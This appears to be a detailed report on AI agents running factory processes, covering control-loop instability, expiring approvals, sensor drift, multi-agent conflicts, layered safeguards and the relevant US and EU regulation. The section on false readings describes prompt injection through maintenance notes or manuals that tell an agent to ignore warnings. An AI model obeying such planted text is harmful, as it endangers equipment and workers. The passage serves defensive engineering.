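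## How can a closed loop fail, and which safeguards contain the failure?

In a closed loop, an AI changes a machine's settings without approval, so a mistake reaches the machine at once and the AI's next decision builds on the result. The loop can fail because its corrections arrive late, its data is wrong, several agents work against each other, or somebody tampers with what the agent reads. Each failure has a safeguard, but none catches every case, so a plant needs several that don't depend on the same sensor. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent damaging equipment, stopping production or hurting someone by running a factory process, but accident records would probably miss most such cases.

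### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose an agent controls the temperature of the tank in which a plant washes its bottles. It takes a reading every ten minutes and corrects the heating. A simple model of this loop is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t − d)

where x is the deviation from the target, k is the strength of the correction, and d is the age of the reading, in ten-minute steps, when the correction takes effect. With k = 0.8, each correction removes 80% of the deviation in the reading it uses. The table starts with a tank that has been 9 °C too warm for at least twenty minutes.

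| Minutes | Deviation with no delay (°C) | With 10 minutes' delay | With 20 minutes' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| 30 | 0.1 | −6.8 | −12.6 |
| 40 | 0.0 | −2.5 | −14.0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −9.7 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| 80 | 0.0 | −1.4 | 19.4 |

With a ten-minute delay, the temperature swings around the target but settles, whereas with a twenty-minute delay the swings keep growing. In the twenty-minute case, the agent corrects the original nine-degree error three times before any reading shows the effect of the first correction, so it removes 21.6 degrees instead of nine.

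With a delay of d steps, the loop settles only if k is above zero and below 2 × cos(dπ / (2d + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay and 0.62 with a two-step delay. This result goes back to *A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976). *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) extends it to two linked quantities.

Waiting for approval adds to the delay d. If an operator takes twenty minutes to accept each correction, a loop that worked well without her can become unstable, even if she approves only proposals that look sensible. Every correction in the last column, for example, was reasonable for the reading it used.

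With two steps of delay, a weaker correction lets the tank settle without overshooting if k is at most about 0.15, but after 90 minutes the tank is still 0.9 °C too warm. A better solution is to allow only one open proposal at a time and take no new reading until the last change has had its full effect. If that cycle takes 30 minutes, the agent can keep k at 0.8, and the deviation falls to less than 0.1 °C after 90 minutes. This works even though the operator's response time will vary. But the agent ignores anything new that happens during the wait, and somebody has to know how long the tank takes to respond.

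### Approvals that expire

A proposal that is right when the operator approves it can be wrong by the time the software carries it out. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this in five simulated computer systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of correctly approved actions were no longer acceptable when tested against the system's state eight simulator steps later. Eight steps take two seconds in a loop that runs four times a second and 40 minutes in one that runs every five minutes. None of the five systems is a factory, so a plant would have to measure its own rate.

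Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / average recent change per step

Suppose the bottling line's gearbox is at 74 °C, its limit is 80 °C, and its temperature has recently changed by 0.5 degrees every five minutes. An approval lasts 12 steps, or an hour. If the temperature changes by two degrees every five minutes, the approval lasts 15 minutes. This rule, with an upper cap on the lifetime, reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did so without reducing performance, while a fixed deadline for every approval made performance clearly worse. The 2:40 p.m. expiry on the bottling line's proposal is a simple but crude fixed deadline of this kind.

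A sudden change can still invalidate an approval before it expires, so the software should also recheck the plant just before it acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared such checks for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. One check blocked an action if anything had changed since the agent's last reading. It stopped every unsafe action but also blocked all 1,600 actions in which the change was harmless. Another check, which tested only the conditions that made the action safe, stopped the same unsafe actions and blocked none of the harmless ones.

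For the bottling line, the software would confirm that the gearbox is still too warm and that the day's last order still finishes at 8 p.m. A new comment in the shift log wouldn't matter. The software also has to run the check and make the change as one operation. When Zheng and colleagues forced changes between a check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

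The condition check missed all five hazards that weren't on its list. Rejecting an expired approval can also be unsafe, as Shraga and colleagues point out. On the bottling line, doing so leaves the worn gearbox running at full speed. The expiry should therefore trigger an alarm or a new proposal.

### Sensors that drift and products that change

A closed loop can hide a faulty sensor. Suppose the washing tank's sensor reads one degree lower each month. The controller keeps the reading at 80 °C by adding heat, so after six months the tank is at 86 °C, though the temperature chart has stayed flat. The fault shows up instead as an unexplained rise in steam use. A plant should monitor the controller's actions as well as the sensor's readings, and regularly compare the sensor with a separate thermometer.

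Sometimes the sensor works correctly but the relationship the model learned no longer holds. Engineers call this concept drift. If the bottling plant switches to heavier bottles, a healthy gearbox may vibrate as much as a worn one did before. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists ageing equipment, variable materials and new process settings among the causes, and notes that drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) also lists equipment changeovers as a cause.

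The usual safeguard compares the model's predictions with what happened and raises an alert when the errors grow. Average errors can miss drift that affects only one product or speed. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) examines this problem. If heavy bottles make up 5% of running time and the error on them grows from 2 to 6 degrees, the average error rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 degrees. Tracking errors separately for each product would reveal the problem if the plant had enough measurements of each.

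An alert also doesn't identify its cause. According to *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025), a sudden change in sensor data can come from a failed sensor or a failing machine. The agent should ignore the first and act on the second. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes software for process plants that uses shift logs and maintenance records to tell such causes apart. The software makes only a limited correction to the model's estimate and returns to the original model when the records are unclear. This design is sensible, but it depends on technicians writing down what they did.

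Retraining the model on recent data can make it fit random noise instead of the real change, according to *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026). A model that learns continuously can also forget older conditions. A plant that retrains during a month of heavy bottles should test the new model on data from last year's light bottles before using it.

### Failures that never reach the data

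Good maintenance prevents the failures that a maintenance model learns from. Suppose a plant fits ten new bearings. One fails after five months and another after nine. Technicians replace two at seven months because the machine is open anyway, and the remaining six at twelve months on schedule. The two failures happened after seven months on average, so a model that used only those would greatly underestimate how long a bearing lasts. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) shows that this bias can lead a plant to replace machines too often. Counting the eight replaced bearings as failures would also bias the estimate, according to *SurvCF(t)* (2026).

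The Kaplan–Meier method uses the replaced bearings correctly. At each failure, it multiplies the survival estimate by the share of bearings still running that did not fail:

- At five months, 9 of 10 survive: 90%.
- At nine months, 6 of the 7 still running survive: 90% × 6/7 = 77%.

About 77% of these bearings would therefore last at least twelve months. But the method assumes that replacements were unrelated to the bearings' condition, as they are on a fixed schedule. If an agent picks out the worst bearings, the ones removed were closer to failure than the ones that stayed, so the method overestimates how long bearings last.

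An agent's successful recommendations can also make the model that replaces it less accurate. If the plant always replaces a bearing when its vibration reaches 1.60 g, its records soon contain no failures at that level. A model trained on those records could predict that 1.60 g is harmless and stop recommending replacements. Bearings would then start to fail again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, describes how each retraining can restart the same problem.

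The plant can get most of the missing information by examining every bearing it removes. It can also let some cheap bearings run until they fail, on machines where a failure would harm nobody and a spare machine can take over. Neither practice helps with a failure that no sensor measures. *The Two-Cent Part That Shut Down a Factory for a Month* (Podgortsev, 2026) describes a stoppage caused by a kind of failure that nobody had thought to monitor.

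### Agents that undo each other's changes

Suppose the bottling plant has separate agents for maintenance, production and energy. The maintenance agent slows the line to 170 bottles a minute and books the new bearing for 8 p.m. The production agent finds that the order will be short and raises the speed to 200. At 5 p.m. electricity becomes more expensive, and the energy agent lowers the speed to 180. Each change serves its agent's goal, but waiting until 8 p.m. for the repair was safe only at 170. At 200, the bearing could reach its limit by 7:40 p.m.

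Agents can also destabilize a process when they agree. If a quality agent and an energy agent both react to an overheated washing tank, their corrections add up. With k = 0.6 and one step of delay, each agent alone is below the stability limit of 1, but together they act like a single agent with k = 1.2, and the temperature swings grow.

The simplest safeguard is to let only one agent change each setpoint, while the others send it requests. Every plan should also list the settings it depends on, so that raising the speed automatically cancels or recalculates the 8 p.m. repair. A minimum time between changes prevents rapid switching. These safeguards do not fully contain failures when agents influence the same machine through different settings, as the cooling agents at Merck did.

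The rule also misses agents that nobody considers part of production. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a security agent that uses six counts of network traffic to decide whether to reboot a live process. A reboot can stop the line in the middle of an order, even though it isn't a setpoint. Suppliers have begun to discuss testing agents together, and a conference in Beijing held a forum on the subject in December, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

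### False readings and hidden instructions

Someone who can falsify a sensor reading can make a correctly working agent do the wrong thing. For example, if a false reading shows that the gearbox is cool, the agent could propose a faster line speed. Language-model agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they can mistake text they read for instructions. A maintenance note or a supplier's manual could contain an instruction to ignore a warning. The software that reads shift logs to explain sensor drift would be vulnerable too.

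Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI agents reached and moved industrial equipment in laboratory tests in 2026. Attacks on plants are also common without AI agents. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, surveyed nearly 700 professionals and found that 34% of organisations with industrial control systems had at least one cyber incident in the past year, up from 22%. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* that the share reporting an incident that affected safety rose from 8% to 13%.

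A plant can guard against false readings by comparing sensors on separate networks and checking whether their readings make physical sense together. If a gearbox appears to get cooler while its speed and load rise, a technician should inspect it. The part of the system that reads free text should have no permission to change settings, because the text may contain hidden instructions. It can pass on a few fixed fields, such as the machine, the part and the repair date, for ordinary software to check. This blocks hidden commands but not plausible false records. If a worn bearing is falsely recorded as replaced yesterday, every field is valid, and the agent may treat the bearing as new.

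### From fixed limits to interlocks

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of the error. Suppose the bottling plant lets its agent set the line speed, and at 3 p.m. the agent decides to raise it from 170 back to 200 bottles a minute, although the gearbox bearing is worn.

The software first checks the command against fixed limits. It accepts speeds from 160 to 200 bottles a minute and lets the speed change by at most 5 each minute, so the line would take six minutes to reach 200. These limits prevent absurd values and sudden jolts, and give people some time to react. But they would still allow 200, so the upper limit should drop to 170 while a bearing warning is open. The limit on the rate of change can also delay a needed correction, so emergency slowdowns must be exempt from it.

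Next, the software rejects actions whose effects are too uncertain, such as when several prediction models disagree, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling tests. But models trained on the same faulty records can agree and all be wrong. A language model's stated confidence is a much worse test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, mostly with small models, 87% of the proposals fell in the highest of ten confidence bands, and stated confidence separated safe actions from unsafe ones barely better than chance.

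The software can then simulate the change before making it. If the simulation predicts that the gearbox will exceed its temperature limit, the software doesn't send the command. However, a simulator's learned model can become less accurate outside the conditions it was trained on, as *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) notes. If the line has never run at 200 with a badly worn bearing, the prediction is a guess. Comparing each prediction with the measured result shows whether the simulator is still reliable, but only after the change has been made.

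In the simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, an independent checker monitors the machine itself. The AI runs the process as long as the checker's readings stay within safe limits. Otherwise, the checker hands control to a simpler, proven controller. It has to switch early enough for that controller to keep the machine safe. Suppose the gearbox must stay below 90 °C and the checker reads its temperature every five minutes. The temperature can rise by two degrees between readings and by another four after the line slows down, so the checker has to switch at 84 °C.

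Automatic switching matters because, as CISA warns, problems in AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. If engineers measured the two degrees on a sound gearbox, that figure may be too low for a damaged one, which may heat up faster. If the AI took over again as soon as the temperature dropped to 83 °C, control could keep switching between the two controllers. A wider gap between the switching temperatures and a person's decision to restart the AI prevent that.

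A timeout handles an agent that crashes or loses its connection. The agent sends a signal every few seconds, and if the signal stops, the programmable logic controller (PLC) changes to a preset speed. Keeping the last speed is simpler, but that speed may be wrong. A timeout does not detect an agent that has frozen and keeps sending the same old value on time. The PLC can detect this if each message includes the time of the sensor reading it is based on.

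All of these safeguards need a fallback for when they reject the AI, usually the conventional controls. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for switching to the fallback, and Google's cooling system switches gradually. The fallback works only if somebody maintains it. When the bottling plant changes to heavier bottles, engineers have to update the conventional control program too, even if it hasn't run for a year. Running without any automatic control is harder still. In the SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said they were fully able to run critical operations manually for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could. SANS recommends testing manual operation at least once a year with the operators who would have to do it.

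The interlocks are the last barrier. They have their own sensors and fixed rules, and the AI has no permission to change them. If the gearbox reaches 95 °C, a separate temperature switch cuts the motor's power, whatever any other software commands. An interlock protects only against the conditions its designers chose to measure. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker went inside a machine to find a laser fault and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker. A closed door usually means nobody is inside, but the interlock detected only whether the door was closed. Likewise, the gearbox interlock doesn't protect against jams, spoiled bottles or a late order.

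### Why more barriers may add little protection

Barriers that share a sensor can fail together more often than independent ones. If two barriers each miss 10% of dangerous situations and fail independently, both miss only 1%. But when half of each barrier's misses happen because a shared temperature sensor reads too low, both fail together in at least 5% of dangerous situations, and adding more barriers that use that sensor doesn't prevent those failures.

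| Barriers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third barrier adds almost no protection if it uses the shared sensor, but if it has its own sensor and fails independently, all three miss in only about 0.5% of cases. A cheap thermometer with its own wiring can therefore add more safety than another sophisticated program.

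Barriers can also share models and data. The uncertainty test and the simulation may use the same model of the gearbox, and the simulation and the fixed limits may read the same table. An operator who approves a change from the screen relies on the same sensor as these barriers. Before a plant counts its barriers, it should list the sensor, model, data table, network and power supply behind each one. The list will miss some connections, such as a technician who makes the same calibration error on two sensors, so no plant should take the 0.5% literally.

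### Has AI control already caused an accident?

The closest reported cases involve robots and laboratory tests. In 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid robot hanging from a crane thrashed about during a test, apparently because its balancing program was badly tuned, and stopped only when someone cut the power, according to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). This control failure endangered people nearby, but the robot wasn't running a production process. In 2026, security researchers using the AI model Claude accidentally destroyed industrial control hardware in a laboratory, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026). They were testing the hardware's security, not using AI to run a plant.

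Incident databases can make such cases look more numerous than they are. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, seems to list the robot incident at least three times. *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025) describes the test as an attack on factory workers, while *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a laboratory test in which the crane collapsed.

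The label "AI" is also unreliable in incident records. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) describes the robot that injured an engineer in 2021 only as "likely AI-enabled or automated". Someone had mistakenly left the robot on during maintenance, and the case reportedly stayed hidden for two years. The separate AI Incident Database lists a factory worker's death in an industrial robot accident, but many such robots only repeat fixed movements.

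Conventional control systems have caused serious accidents, and some of the causes would be just as dangerous with AI. Control Global's *Thousands of deaths from control system cyber incidents* describes an accident at a pesticide plant, which the US Chemical Safety Board investigated. Under pressure to resume production, the company started a new control system before its staff had finished calibrating the sensors. Operators hadn't had enough training and used a workaround for a heater with long-standing problems. An AI added to that plant would have relied on the same uncalibrated sensors.

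The lack of documented accidents is weak evidence that AI control is safe. Few plants use it, and those that do have mostly started with easy processes. Even if 300 lines had run under AI control for a year and reported every accident, a record of zero accidents would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% per line per year.

Most plants don't report every failure, so losses such as a batch of spoiled bottles or a gearbox that wears out two years early rarely appear in public databases. When someone gets hurt, the accident report may cover the machine but not the software that set its speed. For example, the Machine Record's entry on the robotic arm includes the date, the door and the injury, but not what controlled the arm.

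The AI's part is even harder to see in advisory mode, because when an operator accepts a bad proposal, the records show only that the operator changed the speed. To find out later whether the AI contributed to a failure, investigators would need the proposal, the sensor readings behind it, the software version and the time of approval. A plant has to save these from the first day, since nobody can reconstruct them afterward.

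## What do official guidance, standards and law require?

The main US and EU rules don't require an operator to approve every change an AI agent proposes. The most detailed official guidance on AI in plants is voluntary, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Older rules on hazardous processes, machine safety and working hours already apply, whether a person or an AI proposed the change.

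### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, cyber agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published their principles for AI in operational technology. CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work, which is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and what staff need to learn about it.
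- Consider whether AI suits the plant, given the business case, the data and the supplier's role.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and audits.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can monitor the AI and the plant can run without it.

The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. "Limit" is weaker than "avoid", so an AI like the one at Yokkaichi, with fixed limits and conventional control as a fallback, could be consistent with the advice. The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. Plants still have to work out which decisions are about safety. For example, slowing a line to protect a hot gearbox seems to be a production decision, unless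 the gearbox could start a fire.

CISA and its partners also prefer that plants push data out to the AI rather than give it standing access to the plant network. This works if the operator types in the agent's proposals by hand. An agent that sends an approved speed to the PLC needs a connection into the network, which an attacker could also use. The advice therefore favours manual entry, which Google's operators asked to stop doing. A possible compromise is a separate server that accepts only a few kinds of request and checks each one, as in the water-tank prototype.

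In the fictional generator example, the plant wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The risk in the example is premature replacement, but none of these targets measures it directly. False alarms should be "rare", but the example gives no number. Most alerts can be false even if the detector rarely flags a healthy machine, as in the invented plant with 20 machines. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives, which would have been a better target.

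CISA recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from any user's or machine's, so that investigators can tell whether the agent or the operator changed a line speed. It also advises plants to ask suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and to let the plant switch AI features off.

All of this is voluntary, and the document's history lists only the original version. Two related guides followed in April 2026. CISA (2026) announced one on applying "zero trust" to operational technology, which means checking each user and device instead of trusting everything inside the network. A day later, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a joint guide to the risks of AI agents in critical infrastructure.

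### Why a learned model is hard to certify

Functional safety standards apply to equipment that a plant relies on to prevent injuries. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. (A bottling line would normally use the related machinery standards, IEC 62061 or ISO 13849.) Engineers first decide how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, which gives it a safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions needed at most once a year, each level sets a maximum chance of failure when the function is needed:

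| Level | Chance of failure must be below | Failure-free tests needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The last column isn't part of the standards. It shows how much evidence a plant would need if it relied on testing alone.

Engineers can use the records of many identical temperature switches to estimate how often one fails. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, but it can contain mistakes, so the standards require developers to specify what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so nobody can point to the lines of code that make it recognise a failing bearing. It can also pass every test and still fail on an unfamiliar bearing.

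Testing alone would take too long. The plant with 20 machines has about ten failures in 50 weeks, so it would need almost 30 years to collect the 300 cases for SIL 2. Retraining the model would also weaken the evidence from earlier tests.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from safety integrity level (SIL) 2 upwards. Developers can still use it, but they have to justify the choice. Under IEC 61511, a plant can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from a control system outside the safety system. An agent that advises operators through such a control system therefore can't replace a SIL 2 interlock, however accurate it is.

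Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The second is the most practical for a factory agent, because the plant can certify the interlock and leave the agent uncertified. The report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

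A successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first, which covers requirements, as a new project in May 2024. The second gives guidance on the same three uses and includes details on machine learning, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The third contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A supplier that advertises an agent as "certified for functional safety" should therefore be able to name the standard, the certified function and the level.

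### When a new setting needs a formal review

The process safety rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, applies to processes with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It requires a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the plant must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, which procedures must change, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires similar procedures at sites with large amounts of dangerous substances.

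The plant's operating procedures have to include operating limits. Under OSHA's guidance on the rule, operators can adjust the process within those limits, so a new setpoint there doesn't count as a change. Anything outside the limits needs a formal review. The guidance also lists production rates as a possible source of changes to a process. A replacement part that meets the original design specification is a "replacement in kind" and doesn't need a review.

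The rule wouldn't normally cover a bottling line's conveyor, even if the plant's ammonia refrigeration is large enough to be covered. The distinction is still useful for the conveyor. Suppose engineers have approved speeds from 160 to 200 bottles a minute.

| Proposal or change | Formal review? |
|---|---|
| Slow from 200 to 170 | No, the operator can decide |
| Speed up to 210 | Yes, even if the operator agrees |
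| Fit a bearing that meets the same specification | No |
| Fit a cheaper bearing with a lower load rating | Yes |
| Raise the maximum speed in the agent's table to 210 | Yes |
| Let the agent set speeds without approval | Yes |

The last two changes affect every later proposal. Retraining the agent does too, so it deserves at least a short review. A plant should also review combinations of settings, because an optimiser may propose one that no operator has ever used, such as the highest permitted speed with the heaviest bottles and the warmest washing water, even though each setting is within its own limits.

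CISA suggests feeding an advisory AI's recommendations into the plant's existing change management process. The sensible reading is that software checks each proposal against the approved limits and sends only those outside them for full review, because most speed proposals would be out of date before a full review was finished.

### What the EU requires of AI in machinery

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is on a separate list, which includes managing workers.

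Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The systems must be accurate, robust and secure. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a system that acts without approval could comply if people monitor it effectively and can stop it.

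In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle not need a second conformity assessment under the AI Act.

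The Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply in January 2027, six days later than first published, after the EU corrected the date, as IBF Solutions reports. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed uses, including managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
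| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

A plant that adds an agent to an old line becomes responsible as the line's manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan the change, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and requires significant new protective measures. An agent that keeps a bottling line between 160 and 200 bottles a minute probably wouldn't meet that test if the manufacturer designed the line for those speeds. An agent that runs the line at 240 might meet it if the plant needed new guards against bursting bottles.

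Under the new arrangement, a machine's manufacturer may have to make human oversight possible without the AI Act requiring the factory to staff it properly. The requirements that the Commission must copy into the Machinery Regulation include human oversight, logs and incident reports, but not the AI Act's separate duties for companies that use high-risk systems. One of those duties is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. General workplace safety law still applies.

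### Is an agent that only proposes maintenance covered?

Most maintenance agents in factories probably won't be classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) focus on what a system is for and what happens if it fails, rather than on whether a person approves its proposals. Detecting worn parts is a safety function if the supplier intends it to prevent harm to people or property, but not if the aim is only to improve performance. The supplier's instructions and advertising count as evidence of the purpose, so advertising that an agent reduces injuries could change its legal class.

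An agent built to save money can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault in it could cause carbon monoxide to form. The July amendment confirms this approach by excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, but including any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

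If the agent missed a bearing fault on the bottling line, the gearbox would normally seize and the order would be late, but an independent temperature switch prevents a fire. This suggests that the agent is not high-risk. The same agent on a pressure vessel would need a closer look, especially if it could trigger a protective shutdown.

An operator's approval might matter here, because the AI's influence over a hazard is a factor in the draft guidelines. But approval doesn't necessarily remove the danger, since people missed many wrong recommendations in the experiments on oversight. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding, and they predate the July amendment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

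Companies have a few duties even when their agent isn't high-risk. For example, the AI Act requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 it has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Schedules that choose between workers

Scheduling agents are more likely to be high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. It also includes making decisions that affect the terms of employment. The European Commission says human approval doesn't change the classification for these uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* also says a system can be high-risk even if a manager is formally responsible for the final decision.

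Whether a scheduling agent is high-risk depends heavily on the data it uses. In the Commission's example of a high-risk scheduler, software ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. Software that allocates tasks only by availability or a forklift permit is not high-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes shift-scheduling algorithms as presumptively high-risk, a cautious reading that is broader than these examples suggest.

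An agent that only changes the order of jobs on the bottling line is probably not covered by the high-risk rules. One that picks named people for overtime is harder to classify, even if it uses neutral criteria, because overtime affects their hours and pay. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't avoid the rules, since the Commission would assess linked agents together if they serve a high-risk purpose.

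Checking the operators can create the same problem. AI software monitors operators' performance if it scores how long each one spends reviewing proposals and reports the scores to a manager. The Commission would exclude systems used only for safety, but not if the manager also uses the scores to appraise the operators.

A high-risk scheduler that enters the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. A factory could therefore use an older scheduler for years without the protections that a new one must have. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

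### Overtime limits and consultation

The EU's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime, usually averaged over up to four months. It also requires at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Countries can allow exceptions, and some let individual workers agree to exceed 48 hours.

An agent can break these limits if it considers only tonight's order. Suppose the crew normally finishes at 8 p.m. and is due back at 8 a.m. If the agent proposes 1 hour and 40 minutes of overtime, they finish at 9:40 p.m. and can't start again before 8:40 a.m. At 500 cases an hour, the late start means 333 fewer cases unless another crew covers it. To check the weekly limit, the agent needs a record of the overtime each person has already worked, because someone with a 40-hour contract can work at most 136 hours of overtime over 17 weeks. The EU's Court of Justice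 ruled in 2019 that employers must have a system for measuring daily working time, so EU plants should have this data.

US federal law doesn't limit adults' working hours in most factory jobs, but employers generally have to pay hourly workers at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. A US plant's optimiser would therefore treat overtime mainly as a cost, unless someone adds a limit on hours.

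A supervisor's approval may not be enough to make overtime lawful. In Germany, the works council elected by employees generally has to agree to temporary increases in normal working hours. It also has a say in the use of technical systems that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. In a works agreement, the council and the employer can settle in advance how much overtime an agent may propose and what data it may use, so the council doesn't have to decide each time. In unionised US plants, employers have to bargain over working hours.

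EU law requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require employers to inform representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, but not to ask for their consent.

### Who is liable for a harmful proposal?

Suppose an agent proposes a line speed at which bottles can burst, the operator accepts it, and flying glass injures a colleague. In many countries, workers' compensation or accident insurance pays the colleague regardless of fault. In return, the colleague's right to sue the employer is usually limited. Safety authorities can still penalise the employer, for example for letting the agent propose a speed that nobody had reviewed.

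The operator rarely has to pay for damage caused by an ordinary mistake. German courts, for example, don't make employees compensate their employer for slight negligence, and divide the loss between them when the negligence is more serious. She could still face discipline, and possibly prosecution if she ignored an obvious danger.

The injured colleague may also have a claim against the software's supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order the supplier to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

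Under the directive, the operator's mistake doesn't reduce the supplier's liability to the injured colleague if a defect also contributed to the injury. If the operator herself is injured, her fault can reduce her compensation. The supplier may argue that the operator made the final decision, but this argument is weaker if the supplier could foresee that busy operators would approve proposals with little checking, because courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use.

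The directive doesn't cover the gearbox or the lost production, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property used solely for work. For those losses, the plant depends mainly on its contract with the supplier, which may cap the supplier's liability or make the plant responsible for every proposal it accepts. The Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew them in 2025. In the US, liability depends largely on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

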